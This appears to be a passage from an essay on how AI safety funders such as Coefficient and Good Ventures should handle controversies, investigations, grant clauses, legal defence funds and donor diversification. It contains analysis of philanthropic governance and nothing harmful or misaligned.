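A large funder can afford to give grantees generous notice. If the areas it is leaving receive 5 percent of its annual grants, fully funding them all for another year costs 5 percent of one year's giving.

### Investigate before leaving: holds with changes

In a small field, the people best placed to investigate an accusation often know the accused. They may have shared an office or house, or depend on the same funder. An AI safety funder should therefore hire investigators from outside the field.

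The dominant funder also has to be careful about pausing payments during an investigation. When the Needmor Fund suspended its grants to ACORN, other foundations were still funding it. If Coefficient paused payments to a group that gets most of its budget from Coefficient, the group might close before the investigation ended. Coefficient could continue to cover wages and rent while holding back money for new projects.

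Funders and grantees can address some controversies without an investigator. METR or Good Ventures could have answered much of the complaint about the Anthropic shares in an afternoon by publishing what percentage of METR's income came from Good Ventures.

A funder that owns shares in an AI company also has a conflict of interest. If Good Ventures dropped a group soon after the group criticized Anthropic, outsiders would suspect Good Ventures of protecting its investment, even if the group had lost half the grant to fraud. Good Ventures could ask a funder with no such shares to review the evidence and publish a short statement of the reasons for dropping the group.

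### Don't let an inquiry end a grant automatically: holds

Komen's rule against funding groups under investigation would be even more dangerous in AI safety, where a single funder dominates. An opponent could take away most of a group's income by persuading one committee chair to send a letter opening an investigation.

Funders should check their existing agreements for looser versions of the same rule. A clause that lets a foundation end a grant over "legal proceedings" might cover a group that merely received a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit. A better clause would follow the MacArthur Foundation's approach and treat the subpoena only as a reason to ask questions.

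### Count on small donors: fails for most groups

Few AI safety groups are as well known as Planned Parenthood, and some have far larger grants to replace. Redwood Research would need about 540,000 gifts to replace its $36 million grant from Coefficient if each gift were $67, the average pledge on the first day of Planned Parenthood's appeal.

A campaign group with a public following and a small budget could do better. To raise $200,000, it would need about 3,000 gifts of that size, half as many as Planned Parenthood received in a day.

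Employees of AI companies are a more realistic source. Transformer mentions one AI safety researcher who gave $129,000 to political candidates and causes in 2025, and ten people giving that much could replace a grant of more than $1 million. But the groups that judge AI companies need independent money the most, and they may have to refuse donations from the companies' employees.

### Defend grantees jointly: holds with changes

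The joint letters of 2025 gave each foundation cover because hundreds of others also signed. AI safety has too few large funders for this to work. Critics would see a letter signed by Good Ventures, a few Anthropic employees and their advisers as proof that the field is coordinated.

Practical help would do more, particularly with legal bills that insurers may not cover. Suppose 50 groups each have a 4 percent chance every year of facing a $250,000 legal bill. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, or $10,000 per group, which funders could easily pay into a common defense fund. The fund would need reserves larger than this average because legal demands arrive in batches, and seven at once would cost $1.75 million.

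Public defenses of a grantee will be more convincing from outside the field, such as from free speech groups or older foundations with no AI investments. They should also not promise loyalty. Funders can oppose an abusive subpoena and still ask the grantee hard questions about its finances.

### Spread controversial work across funders: holds with changes

Moskovitz and his critic Oliver Habryka agreed on this lesson, and the new donors make it more practical than in 2024. But much of the new money depends on the same few companies. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations.

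Suppose a group has three equal funders, each with a 10 percent chance of stopping next year. If their reasons for stopping are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. If all three hold AI shares and will stop if and only if those shares crash, the chance is 10 percent, and the group is no safer than with one funder.

Funders can also share a bias without sharing an investment. Ten donors who follow one adviser's recommendations are likely to reject the same group. Including donors from rival companies might help, since OpenAI's shareholders have little reason to protect Anthropic. But money from a company's rivals would support the accusation OpenAI made when it asked nonprofits whether Musk was paying them.

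A controversial group would therefore gain most from a donor whose wealth comes from a different source than its main funder's and who makes decisions independently. METR already has several such donors. An unpopular group will find them harder to recruit, and the main funder could help by paying for the search, which Open Philanthropy declined to do for Lightspeed Grants in 2023.

### Should AI safety funders be more cautious than others?

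There is a serious case that they should. When a field shares one reputation, a scandal at one group damages uninvolved groups too, which raises *s* in the funder's calculation. AI safety groups also need officials and companies to believe them, and extra money can't quickly restore lost trust. Wealthy opponents can make sure the people whose trust matters most hear about a scandal.

The best argument for caution is that the main donor might lose patience. Coefficient gave $157 million for technical AI safety research in 2025, most of it presumably from Good Ventures. If one embarrassing grant raised the chance of losing that support by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $1.57 million a year, more than many small grants are worth. On this view, Moskovitz's decision to drop causes he didn't want to defend may have protected the grants he kept.

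But caution about individual grantees would not have prevented most of the recent attacks. Critics attacked METR, which is about as respectable as an AI safety group can be, for its supposed financial ties and its staff's friendships with AI company employees. A funder that had dropped every eccentric project could still have faced the same accusation. Disclosure and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would have helped more.

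A dominant funder's caution also does more harm than an ordinary funder's. If one of 50 similar foundations avoids a strange idea, the other 49 can still fund it, but work that the main AI safety funder avoids may not happen, and some researchers will not bother to propose anything like it. Not long ago, most donors found concern about dangerous AI strange. In his annual letter, Berger names losing the willingness to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics as a risk of Coefficient's growth.

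AI safety funders have good reason to be stricter than other foundations about grantees' conduct, including audits, harassment complaints, conflicts of interest and honesty, because a failure at one group can hurt the others. They have much less reason to drop a well-run group because its conclusions sound odd or offend a company.

If a funder declines a risky grant at the start, the field loses whatever the group would have done. Making the grant and then leaving at the first hostile article does more harm, because by then people have quit other jobs to do the work.
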